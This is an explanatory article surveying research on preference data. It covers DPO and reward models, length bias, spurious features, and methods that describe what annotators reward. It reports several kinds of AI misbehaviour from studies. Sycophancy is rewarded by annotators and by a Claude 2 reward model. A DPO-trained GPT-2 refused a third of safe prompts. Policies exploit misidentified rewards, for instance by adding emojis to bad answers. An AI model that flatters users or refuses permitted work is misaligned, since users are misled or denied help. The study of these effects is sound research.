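# Automatically describing what separates preferred from rejected responses in preference data

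## What preference data record and what a description of them claims

Developers usually finish training a chatbot on preference data, a large collection of comparisons in which a person or another model read two responses to the same prompt and picked the better one. Training on these comparisons makes responses like the picked ones more likely. The data therefore strongly influence how long the chatbot's answers are, how readily it refuses requests and whether it goes along with a user who is mistaken. Annotators rarely write down the reasons for their choices, and a single dataset can contain more than two hundred thousand comparisons.

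In the last few years, researchers have built automatic procedures that describe such a dataset in short, plain statements, for example that the chosen responses use more headings, or that the rejected ones more often admit uncertainty. Such a procedure is a *description method*, and a property it describes is a *trait*. There are two older ways to find out what a dataset rewards. In an attribute audit, researchers pick traits in advance, measure them in the responses and test whether they predict the choice. In reward model probing, they study what raises the scores of a model trained on the data. All of this work tends to produce claims like "annotators prefer confident answers", which can mean several different things.

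### From a comparison to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One response, from the model Flan-T5-XXL, is only "Jacob Zuma". The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking the latest sources. The annotator chose the second response, which is more up to date but also many times longer, written in full sentences and hedged. The label would be the same whichever of these differences the annotator cared about.

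To learn from such bits, developers usually assume a model of choice that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

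If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. A *reward model* is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the observed choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

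As Liu and colleagues point out, the pairs determine only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. For the same reason, a trait that both responses in every pair share equally does not affect the fit.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method (DPO) starts from the same goal of high reward with a penalty for straying. The policy $\pi^*$ that best meets this goal, a policy being the model's distribution over responses, has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

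$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to that prompt. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

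over all pairs. In effect, it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with where the model began. If one thinks of each response as a list of features with adjustable weights, both methods come down to logistic regression on the difference between the chosen list and the rejected list. The annotator's reasons enter neither.

### What a dataset can measure and what it expresses

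Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which introduces a description method built on sparse autoencoders, write the process behind a preference dataset as a product of three factors:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p).$$

A prompt $p$ comes first, often from the annotator. A source, usually one or more language models, then supplies two responses, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the annotator supplies the label $y$.

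A *measurable preference* is a trait on which the two responses differ often enough for the dataset to show any preference about it. Whether a trait qualifies depends only on the prompts and responses, so a developer can check it before paying for labels. An *expressed preference* is a trait that predicts which response the annotators chose, so identifying one also requires their labels.

The distinction matters most when something is missing from a description. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate responses offers only secular comfort, nobody can choose a religious one, and the dataset will contain no preference about religion.

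They then measured how often this happens, with 21 language models and a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. The values people favoured in a response varied widely within every country, but the values in the models' responses did not. When a model produced four candidates by repeated random sampling, the usual method, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards economic and physical security. A prompt that asked a single model for four responses with diverse values raised the shares to 60% and 53%. So a trait can be absent from a description because annotators were indifferent to it or because it never varied among the responses, and we cannot tell which from the labels alone.

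Most of the research draws on a handful of datasets, and they differ in all three factors:

- HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, has two subsets. In one, people asked a model for help and the labels mark the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to draw out harmful behaviour and the labels mark the less harmful response.
- Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a public website where visitors put any question they like to two unnamed models and vote. The votes also produce a ranking of models.
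- PRISM collects conversations about values and contested topics with people from diverse demographic groups, who compared responses from 21 models.
- Community Alignment is the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built after their survey: 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, among candidates that a model wrote under instructions to vary the values. For 44% of the choices the annotator also wrote an explanation.
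- Stanford Human Preferences pairs comments from the forum Reddit. People wrote the responses, and upvotes stand in for the label. Movva and colleagues keep only the pairs in which the winning comment has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other.
- AlpacaEval has 648 pairs, each with labels from four annotators. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use it to test a description method that returns written principles, such as an instruction to select the more polite response.

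A preference expressed in any of these datasets is specific to that dataset's mix of prompts, responses and annotators. Someone who votes on Chatbot Arena after asking for a joke is doing a different task from someone who rates answers about abortion for PRISM.

### Coverage, accuracy and win-rate change

To measure a trait, researchers first decide which response in each pair has more of it. A program can do this for emojis by counting them, but for a trait like "admits uncertainty", researchers usually ask an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to answer "the first", "the second" or "neither". Findeis and colleagues do this for each principle and compare the answers with the labels to sort the pairs into correct, incorrect and not relevant. *Coverage* is the share of pairs to which the trait applies, and *accuracy* is the share of those pairs in which the chosen response has more of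 it.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. In 400 of them, exactly one response contains emojis, and that response wins 250 times. The trait "contains emojis" then has a coverage of 40% and an accuracy of 62.5%. Findeis and colleagues rank principles by correct minus incorrect pairs, which here gives 250 − 150 = 100. By default, they also drop any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data, even if it predicts preferences well.

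An accuracy of 62.5% over 400 pairs looks like a clear liking for emojis. Now sort the pairs by length.

| | Pairs | Emoji response wins | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji response is the longer one | 300 | 225 (75%) | 225 (75%) |
| Emoji response is the shorter one | 100 | 25 (25%) | 75 (75%) |
| No difference in emojis | 600 | – | 450 (75%) |

The longer response wins three times in four in every row, regardless of emojis. Emojis seemed to help only because they appeared three times as often in the longer response as in the shorter one.

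*Win-rate change* builds this correction in. It is how much more or less often a response wins when it has a trait, while named controls such as length stay constant. Movva and colleagues estimate it with a logistic regression,

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma x),$$

where $y=1$ means that the first response won, $D$ is 1 if the trait is stronger in the first response and 0 if it is stronger in the second, and $x$ is the difference in word count. Pairs without a difference in the trait drop out. The win-rate change is the average gap between the predictions for $D=1$ and $D=0$ at the same length difference.

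Without the control, the emoji figure would be 62.5% − 37.5% = +25 points. With $x$ simplified to +1 when the first response is longer and −1 when it is shorter, the fit gives $\gamma = \ln 3$ and $\beta = 0$, and the win-rate change is zero. (Measured against a coin toss, the uncontrolled figure would be 12.5 points, so the baseline needs checking before one compares numbers across studies.)

The correction accounts only for variables that someone thought to control for. If the analyst had controlled for politeness instead, the 25 points for emojis would probably have remained.

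### Three questions behind one sentence

"Annotators prefer responses with emojis" might answer any of these:

1. Which traits go with the labels?
2. Which traits moved the annotators?
3. Which traits will a model trained on the labels learn?

We can answer the first question by counting, as long as we state what we controlled for. In the invented dataset, emojis correlate with the labels overall, but not when the responses being compared are equally long.

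The second question is causal. Would the annotator have chosen differently if someone had removed only the emojis? *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives conditions under which an association in preference data can be read as causal. The main conditions are that no hidden factor influences both which texts people see and how they judge them, and that every relevant combination of traits has some chance of appearing.

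Ordinary data collection makes it hard to generalize to other people or to other combinations of traits. Suppose that medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers because of their profession. Jargon will then be correlated with winning, but the correlation will provide little evidence of what a layperson would pick. Complete answers also tend to be long, so few answers are both complete and succinct, and the data contain few comparisons that could separate a preference for completeness from a preference for length.

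HH-RLHF has the first problem by design, because the annotators who judged helpfulness wrote different kinds of prompts from those who judged harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on a version of the dataset in which the kind of prompt always matched the annotator's aim. They tested the models on pairs where the two did not match, such as a prompt meant to draw out harm but labeled for helpfulness. All three model designs scored below 55%, hardly better than guessing.

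Asking annotators for their reasons helps somewhat. But written explanations are often short, and people are poor at reporting what drove their judgement, as Movva and colleagues note, citing a classic 1977 psychology paper.

### Why a model can learn a trait that moved nobody

The third question is separate from the second because a model may not learn what the annotators cared about. Training depends only on which features separate winners from losers. Movva and colleagues note in a footnote that they cannot be sure their features affect human choices, but that models can learn even features that do not. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) had already studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that learned rewards go wrong more easily when irrelevant features are present, when the labels are noisy and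 when the learner observes only part of the situation.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out the mechanism for DPO in a simplified setting, where the policy is a weighted sum of fixed features and training moves the weights only a little. They split the features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which merely go along with that. Let $\mu$ be the average difference in features between chosen and rejected responses, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of average products of those differences. Training settles where the change in weights $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

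$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

A spurious feature can pick up weight in two ways. It may be more common in chosen responses, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias. Or it may correlate with a causal feature and take over part of that feature's weight, which they call leakage. They prove that if either is present, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero.

The word "generically" allows for exceptions, as the emoji example shows. Suppose that the annotators cared only about length. If both differences are coded as +1, −1 or 0, the averages are $\mu = (0.5,\ 0.1)$ for length and emojis, and the average product of the two is 0.2. Mean bias and leakage are both present, but they cancel exactly, so the equation gives emojis a weight of zero. A model with a perfect measure of length gains nothing from using emojis as a stand-in for it. If the model's internal measure of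 length instead points the wrong way in one pair out of ten, at random, the same equation gives emojis a quarter of the weight of length. Real models have to infer traits like correctness or helpfulness from text, and their measures of those traits are surely right less than nine times in ten, so it seems reasonable to expect that they normally put some weight on stand-ins.

More data of the same kind does not help, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are properties of the source, and extra pairs only make the estimates of them more precise. *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a LessWrong post about the same work, reports the effect in a small neural network. The network's accuracy on test pairs that reversed the spurious correlation stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

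Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between hotels. Only price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but in the training data, building age, lobby size and number of employees had a 0.99 correlation with quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time when this correlation held, 74% when it was removed and 64% when it was reversed. These drops are probably near the upper end of what one should expect, because with so high a correlation, the two kinds of feature favored different hotels in hardly any training pairs.

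Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a more ordinary level of correlation. In UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written ratings, truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63. They generated labels from a fixed mix of the two traits, trained reward models at several levels of correlation and tested them on pairs where the correlation was negative. With a training correlation of 0.6, accuracy fell from 67.8% on familiar data to 59.7% on these pairs. With no correlation in training, it still fell from 69.3% to 64.5%, so correlation accounts for only about three points of the drop at 0.6. Both traits also counted towards the label in this study, but the models weighted them wrongly, which a list of expressed preferences would not reveal.

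In this work, a "spurious" trait is one that *should not* count, though it may well have influenced annotators. If confident wording swayed them, confidence is a cause of the labels, and a model that learns it has fitted the data correctly. If annotators ignored the wording and always chose the better answer, a model may still put weight on confidence if better answers tended to sound more confident.

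Weight on a stand-in does no harm while the stand-in occurs together with the feature it stands in for, but training can separate the two. Tien and colleagues observed that optimising a policy against a misidentified reward pushes it away from the examples the reward was learned from, towards behaviour with high predicted reward and low true reward. For example, a chatbot trained to score well can add emojis to a short, bad answer, and the original pairs may contain almost no such answers.

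## Audits by people and tests of traits chosen in advance

Before automatic description methods existed, researchers could investigate what a preference dataset rewards by reading a sample of it, or by picking a trait and testing whether it predicts which response was preferred. They still use both approaches. Much of what people believe about preference data, such as that it favours long answers and flattery, comes from tests of chosen traits published in 2023. Researchers were still correcting those results in autumn 2026.

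### Reading the data

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) was the first outside audit of a preference dataset, as far as its authors knew. It deals mainly with the harmlessness subset of HH-RLHF, whose annotators had no guidelines on what counts as harm. To see what the annotators had chosen, the researchers read 400 conversations, worked out three categories and hand-coded a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen conversations.

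The model declined to help or explained what was wrong with the request, as one would expect in a dataset about harmlessness, in only 11.8% of these 4,200 examples. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, producing gibberish, repeating the question or asking what the user meant. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. In one of them, the user wants to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the chosen reply recommends places to buy a slave. Annotators presumably picked such responses because the alternative was worse.

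It would be hard to get this result from the labels, because a model fitted to them learns nothing from what both responses share. If both responses help with a crime and the slightly vaguer one is preferred, the pair records a preference for vagueness, and a correct description of the difference will not mention the crime. How often a trait appears in the chosen responses still matters, because developers often train a model to imitate those responses before preference training starts, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their experiments. But they coded only the chosen responses, so we don't know how often the rejected ones were gibberish too, and we can't calculate an accuracy for any trait from their percentages.

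One person coded each conversation, and the researchers coded 400 of them a second time to check agreement. The category totals were nearly identical (184 unhelpful conversations in one coding, 183 in the other), but Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.50. With categories of these sizes, that means the two codings matched for about 70% of the conversations. For example, one reader found a lukewarm comment on Black Lives Matter acceptable, and another found it harmful. So the totals are probably reliable, but the code for any single conversation is much less reliable.

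They also used DPO to train three older models that hadn't had extensive safety training. The version of GPT-2 large trained on all of HH-RLHF used "sorry" in 20% of its outputs and refused 34% of safe test prompts. Both figures were 0.1% for the version trained only on the helpfulness subset. Some of that is ordinary overcaution, but if nearly half of the chosen harmlessness responses are failures to understand, it isn't surprising that a model learns to apologise for not understanding.

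### Labels that contradict each other

A sample of 4,200 is less than 3% of HH-RLHF. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search the whole dataset for conflicting labels.

They gave a language model a prompt with both responses and noted the probability it assigned to the annotator's recorded choice. Then they put each of the 15 most similar pairs, one at a time and with its label, before the question and noted how the probability changed. A label is suspicious if these examples make the recorded choice much less likely. A large rise is also suspicious, because it mostly occurs when the initial probability was very low. They flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 training pairs, and an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each one with the similar pair that contradicted it most.

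The judge confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these comparisons, which yielded 3,873 records with flawed labels. In some, the annotator had preferred an evasive answer to a useful one, and in others, harmful instructions to a safe refusal. The judge rated the flagged record as mislabeled in 32% of cases, but it also rated 15% of randomly picked records as mislabeled. If the 15% figure were accurate, the training set would contain about 24,000 wrong labels.

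The count of 3,873 errors in the training labels probably shouldn't be taken at face value. Nobody asked people to recheck those labels. On the test split, where Gemini confirmed 191 errors, Song and colleagues also asked two models from other companies. All three models agreed on only 48% of the pairs and jointly confirmed 38 errors. If they confirmed the training errors at the same rate, fewer than 800 of the 3,873 would remain. Some of the contradictions are surely honest disagreements, since two annotators can want different things in similar conversations without either making a mistake.

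Conflicting labels make every trait look less predictive. If 15% of labels were flipped at random, a trait that would otherwise predict the chosen response 80% of the time would have a measured accuracy of only 71%. A model may also learn very little from conflicting labels. After DPO training on the full dataset, the model favoured the chosen response in 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of contradictory ones, presumably because similar pairs with the opposite preference outnumbered them.

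### Length, from the data to the trained model

The simplest attribute audit measures length, which a program can count without a judge. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often always picking the longer response would predict the label in three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In Stack, the labels come from upvotes on the technical forum StackExchange. In RLCD, a model wrote a better and a worse response under different instructions, which determine the label. The researchers then examined the role of length in the reward model and in reinforcement learning, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters.

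| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of "the longer response wins" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the gain in reward left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

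On WebGPT, picking the longer response predicts the annotator's choice only slightly better than chance. Yet the WebGPT reward model's scores follow length more closely than those of the other two. The strength of a preference in the data can therefore be a poor guide to how strongly a reward model will learn it. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses in each training pair. For most pairs, the gap stayed close to zero. Where it was large, the longer response usually had the higher score, even when the annotator had chosen the shorter one. A minority of easy pairs, in which length predicts the annotator's choice, may have had most of the influence on training.

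Reinforcement learning then made the responses longer, from 100 to 230 tokens on average for WebGPT. To separate length from everything else, the researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. For WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained. They also replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on length,

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

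which is highest when the response has exactly $L$ tokens (156 for WebGPT). Models trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as models trained on the learned reward.

LLM judges decided these comparisons and may favor longer answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. For WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the formula (141 tokens against 118), yet the longest-of-eight answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues think the penalty for moving too far from the starting model ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to write longer answers.

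They also tried removing pairs until the longer and the shorter response won equally often at each difference in length. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy then fell to 52.6%, so the model had apparently learned little besides length. In RLCD, the correlation with length dropped only from 0.67 to 0.62.

It is unclear whether a preference for longer answers is a fault. Longer answers often contain more information, and the raw accuracy with which one trait predicts preferences cannot separate the effect of length from that of information.

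### Two dozen traits at once

Separating traits that tend to occur together requires measuring all of them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* to find out whether human feedback encourages *sycophancy*, the habit of seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a false belief.

They had Claude 2 brainstorm possible traits and merged those with similar meanings, leaving about two dozen. The list includes "truthful", "empathetic", "authoritative" and "concise", as well as two versions of agreement with the user, one for beliefs the user stated and one for beliefs the user only implied. GPT-4 then compared the responses in 15,000 randomly chosen pairs from the helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF. For each trait, it judged which response had more of it or whether they tied, making about 360,000 judgements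 in total.

If $\phi_i$ is +1 when response A has more of trait $i$, −1 when B does and 0 for a tie, the model of the choice is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

The researchers fitted the weights $\alpha_i$ by Bayesian logistic regression, starting from the assumption that each weight is probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. They then used the data to update this assumption, which gave a range of plausible values for each weight with the other traits held constant.

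Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which response won, and truthfulness also raised a response's chance of winning. No trait changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which is about 12 points as a win-rate change. But if three traits with effects this large all favour the same response, its chance of winning is 67%.

Together, the traits predicted 71.3% of 1,000 held-out choices. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, a difference well within chance for a test of this size. But several of the traits, such as "informative", "relevant" and "better written", are nearly synonyms for "good". When GPT-4 judges which response is better written, it may partly be judging which response is better overall. In that case, the high accuracy is evidence that GPT-4 and the annotators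 prefer similar responses, but weaker evidence of why they prefer them.

Sharma and colleagues checked their ranking by leaving out a sixth of the data at a time, and by dropping one trait at a time and refitting the others. Agreement with the user stayed near the top throughout, although "authoritative" overtook it in some versions. These checks can show the effect of removing a listed trait, but not the effect of omitting one that was never listed, such as length in words. The closest listed trait is "concise". If longer responses also tend to agree more with the user, part of the weight on agreement is due to length, and refitting would not reveal this.

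A regression of this kind also assumes that a trait has the same effect everywhere. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested ten language models as reward models for HH-RLHF and then added four measured traits to the text: length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity between response and prompt. Each trait had a weak effect alone, but their interactions mattered. With the traits added, the score for separating chosen from rejected responses rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is surprisingly large, since all four traits can be computed from text the models had already read.

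A trait such as refusal can look weak and still matter. Suppose refusals win 80% of the time when the prompt is harmful and 20% of the time when it is innocent. In an equal mix of the two, refusal predicts the preferred response with 50% accuracy, so a test that ignores the type of prompt would show no effect.

### When agreeing is the right answer

The same problem affects the finding on sycophancy, because a good response agrees with the user when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an LLM judge decide whether each claim a user made was valid and rate each response to it on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, the judge matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

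They applied this to conversations from three datasets and counted how often the chosen response was more validating than the rejected one, and how often less. The last two columns of the table show coverage and accuracy calculated from their counts.

| | Chosen more validating | Chosen less validating | Gap | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 60% | 59% |
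| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 48% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 30% | 52% |

When one response was more validating than the other, annotators in the first two datasets favoured it equally strongly. The gaps differ because ties are more common in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, annotators showed hardly any preference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple claim that annotators teach models to flatter, because the gaps are often largest where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap is about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But the largest gap they highlight is 23.4 points, for *invalid* moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People worry about this kind of case, even if it is a small part of the data. Some of these figures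 may be based on little more than 100 comparisons, so they could be off by ten points or more. A plausible reason for the difference is that people on Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions and like to hear that they were right in their own quarrels, while the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF only played the part of a user.

The gap also varies with the stakes of the conversation. From low to high stakes, it rises from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but falls from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A single number for the preference for flattery averages over all this variation. It is also a raw difference, so length or warmth could account for part of it.

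A preference dataset may reward flattery without being the main reason that a chatbot flatters. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, on three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the model's score before preference training was already at least 92% of its later score. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

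### Experiments with wording

All of these audits use existing responses. A researcher can better test whether a trait influenced the annotator by writing responses that differ in that trait and showing them to people.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment on confidence. The researchers generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to mark errors and give overall scores. People preferred the more assertive outputs. Assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors, and their overall scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. This is a problem for attribute audits in general. If confident wording makes errors harder to notice, people's ratings of correctness already include some of the effect of confidence, so holding those ratings constant won't fully show whether annotators reward confidence or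 correctness.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's", 68% with "It is likely it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Nearly all the paper's percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so only the large differences are informative. Reliance also differs from preference, since a user may act on a confident answer and still prefer one that admits doubt.

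Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment on sycophancy. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write two responses to each, a convincing one that agreed with the mistaken user and a helpful one that explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The workers did not hold these beliefs themselves, so the experiment measured how well outsiders can spot a persuasive falsehood. People who do hold the beliefs might choose the agreeing response more often.

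The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic response over a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction gave no details, so the two responses differed in detail as well as sycophancy, which shows that even in an experiment it takes care to change only one trait. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, though for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

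### The trait that nobody listed

Results from these designs are easy to interpret because someone defined each trait, such as "validating" or "longer", before looking at the labels, and anyone can apply the definition again. Human readers also bring judgement that a program lacks, but they take longer and disagree with one another. Annotators' written reasons are too unreliable to replace an audit and are more useful as a check on automatic descriptions.

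The more basic limit is that an audit can only test the traits on its list. A recent example comes from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026). While reviewing papers on language processing, the researchers noticed that many had become irritating because they kept stating what the work does *not* do. They counted one phrase of this kind, "rather than", and found that its rate had risen from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 papers to 0.99 in 2026 papers. Two of them then labelled 1,000 uses without knowing which year each came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. They seldom agreed on which ones, but about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed any given reader.

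They turned to preference data only after that. They compared chosen with rejected responses in four datasets and gave open reward models counterfactual pairs, in which a sentence appears once with "rather than" and once without it. Both the annotators and the reward models favoured the phrase. A few lines of code can count "rather than" in any preference dataset, so anyone could have run this test years earlier. Nobody had a reason to until the habit had spread from chatbots into papers and reviewers had grown tired of it.

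Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that pairwise comparison itself produces such habits. Ruling out an alternative can look careful and precise in a single response, so an annotator who sees it once may reward it. It grows annoying when repeated over many pages, but an annotator comparing two short responses never reads that much.

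## Language models that read pairs and propose descriptions

In most description methods, a language model reads a few examples and proposes traits, and an LLM judge then checks each proposal against many more examples. It doesn't matter much if most of the proposals are wrong, as long as the check catches them and takes little compute.

### Describing the difference between two sets of text

Researchers worked out this design before they applied it to preference data. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, posed the task of finding a statement that is truer of one set of texts than of another. For a statement $s$, such as "is more positive", let $h_s(x_1,x_0)$ be 1 if people would say that it fits text $x_1$ better than text $x_0$, and 0 otherwise. The score of the statement is

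$$\mathrm{CA}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1 \sim D_1,\; x_0 \sim D_0}\big[h_s(x_1,x_0)\big],$$

the chance that $s$ correctly tells which of two randomly drawn texts came from the set $D_1$. A statement unrelated to the difference scores about 0.5.

GPT-3 proposed the descriptions. Its prompt had room for only about 2,000 tokens, so each prompt contained five texts from each set, followed by the opening of a sentence for GPT-3 to complete, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". If the sets overlap, five random texts from each may not show the difference, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the sets apart and took many of the examples from the texts it classified most confidently. Prompts with different samples produced 60 candidate statements.

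The verifier was a smaller question-answering model. It read one text from each set and answered whether the statement fitted the first better. The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the order of the texts the second time, so that a bias toward answering "yes" would cancel out. They scored each candidate on 400 random pairs and kept the best five.

The test used 54 classification datasets for which people had already written down what distinguishes one class from the other. A mid-sized GPT-3 proposing descriptions without a verifier came close to the human description on 4 of them. Adding the verifier raised this to 17, training the proposer for the task raised it to 33, and using the largest GPT-3 raised it to 41.

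In one case the system improved on the human description. Several research groups had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries, and the paper that introduced SUBJ confirms that the sentences came from these two sources.

Two sets of text can also differ in many ways that nobody cares about. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore added the user's goal to the proposer's prompt. If the goal is to learn how the style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones, the statement "achieves higher scores" is perfectly true and useless. They also changed the score to

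$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_B}[T(h,x)],$$

where $T(h,x)$ is how certain people are that statement $h$ is true of text $x$. If 30% of the texts in set A and 20% of those in set B clearly mention family, then "mentions family" scores 0.1.

The system was tested on 300 artificial problems, each with one difference relevant to the goal and a more obvious one that wasn't, such as the language of the texts. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system's top answer was right in 27% of cases. Without the goal this fell to 15%, without the verifier to 8%, and without either to 5%.

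The verifier's scores also tended to be too high. In reviews of a low-cost airline, "mentions lack of legroom" scored 0.38 with the verifier but 0.16 based on human raters' answers. The verifier's score was too high in all five examples that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail. Selection probably explains some of this, since a statement that the verifier happens to overrate is more likely to pass.

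### What changes when the data are pairs

One could apply these systems to preference data by putting all the chosen responses in one set and all the rejected ones in the other. But this would ignore that both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

Suppose that half of the prompts in a dataset need answers of about 20 words, the other half need answers of about 400, and the chosen response is always 10% longer than the rejected one. Within pairs, "is longer" always predicts the choice. If we instead compare a chosen and a rejected response drawn at random, half of the time they answer different kinds of prompt, and the difference in length comes mostly from the prompts. Accuracy falls to 75%, and it would approach 50% with a wider range of prompts.

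A description method for pairs should compare the two responses to each prompt directly. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt can't account for a difference between them. But the prompt still determines which traits make sense. For example, "ends the story more definitively" can only apply when the user asked for a story.

### Inverse Constitutional AI, step by step

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues reverse this. They start from existing judgements and look for the constitution that would best reproduce them:

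$$\arg\max_{c}\ \big\{\text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big)\ \text{ such that }\ |c| \le n\big\}.$$

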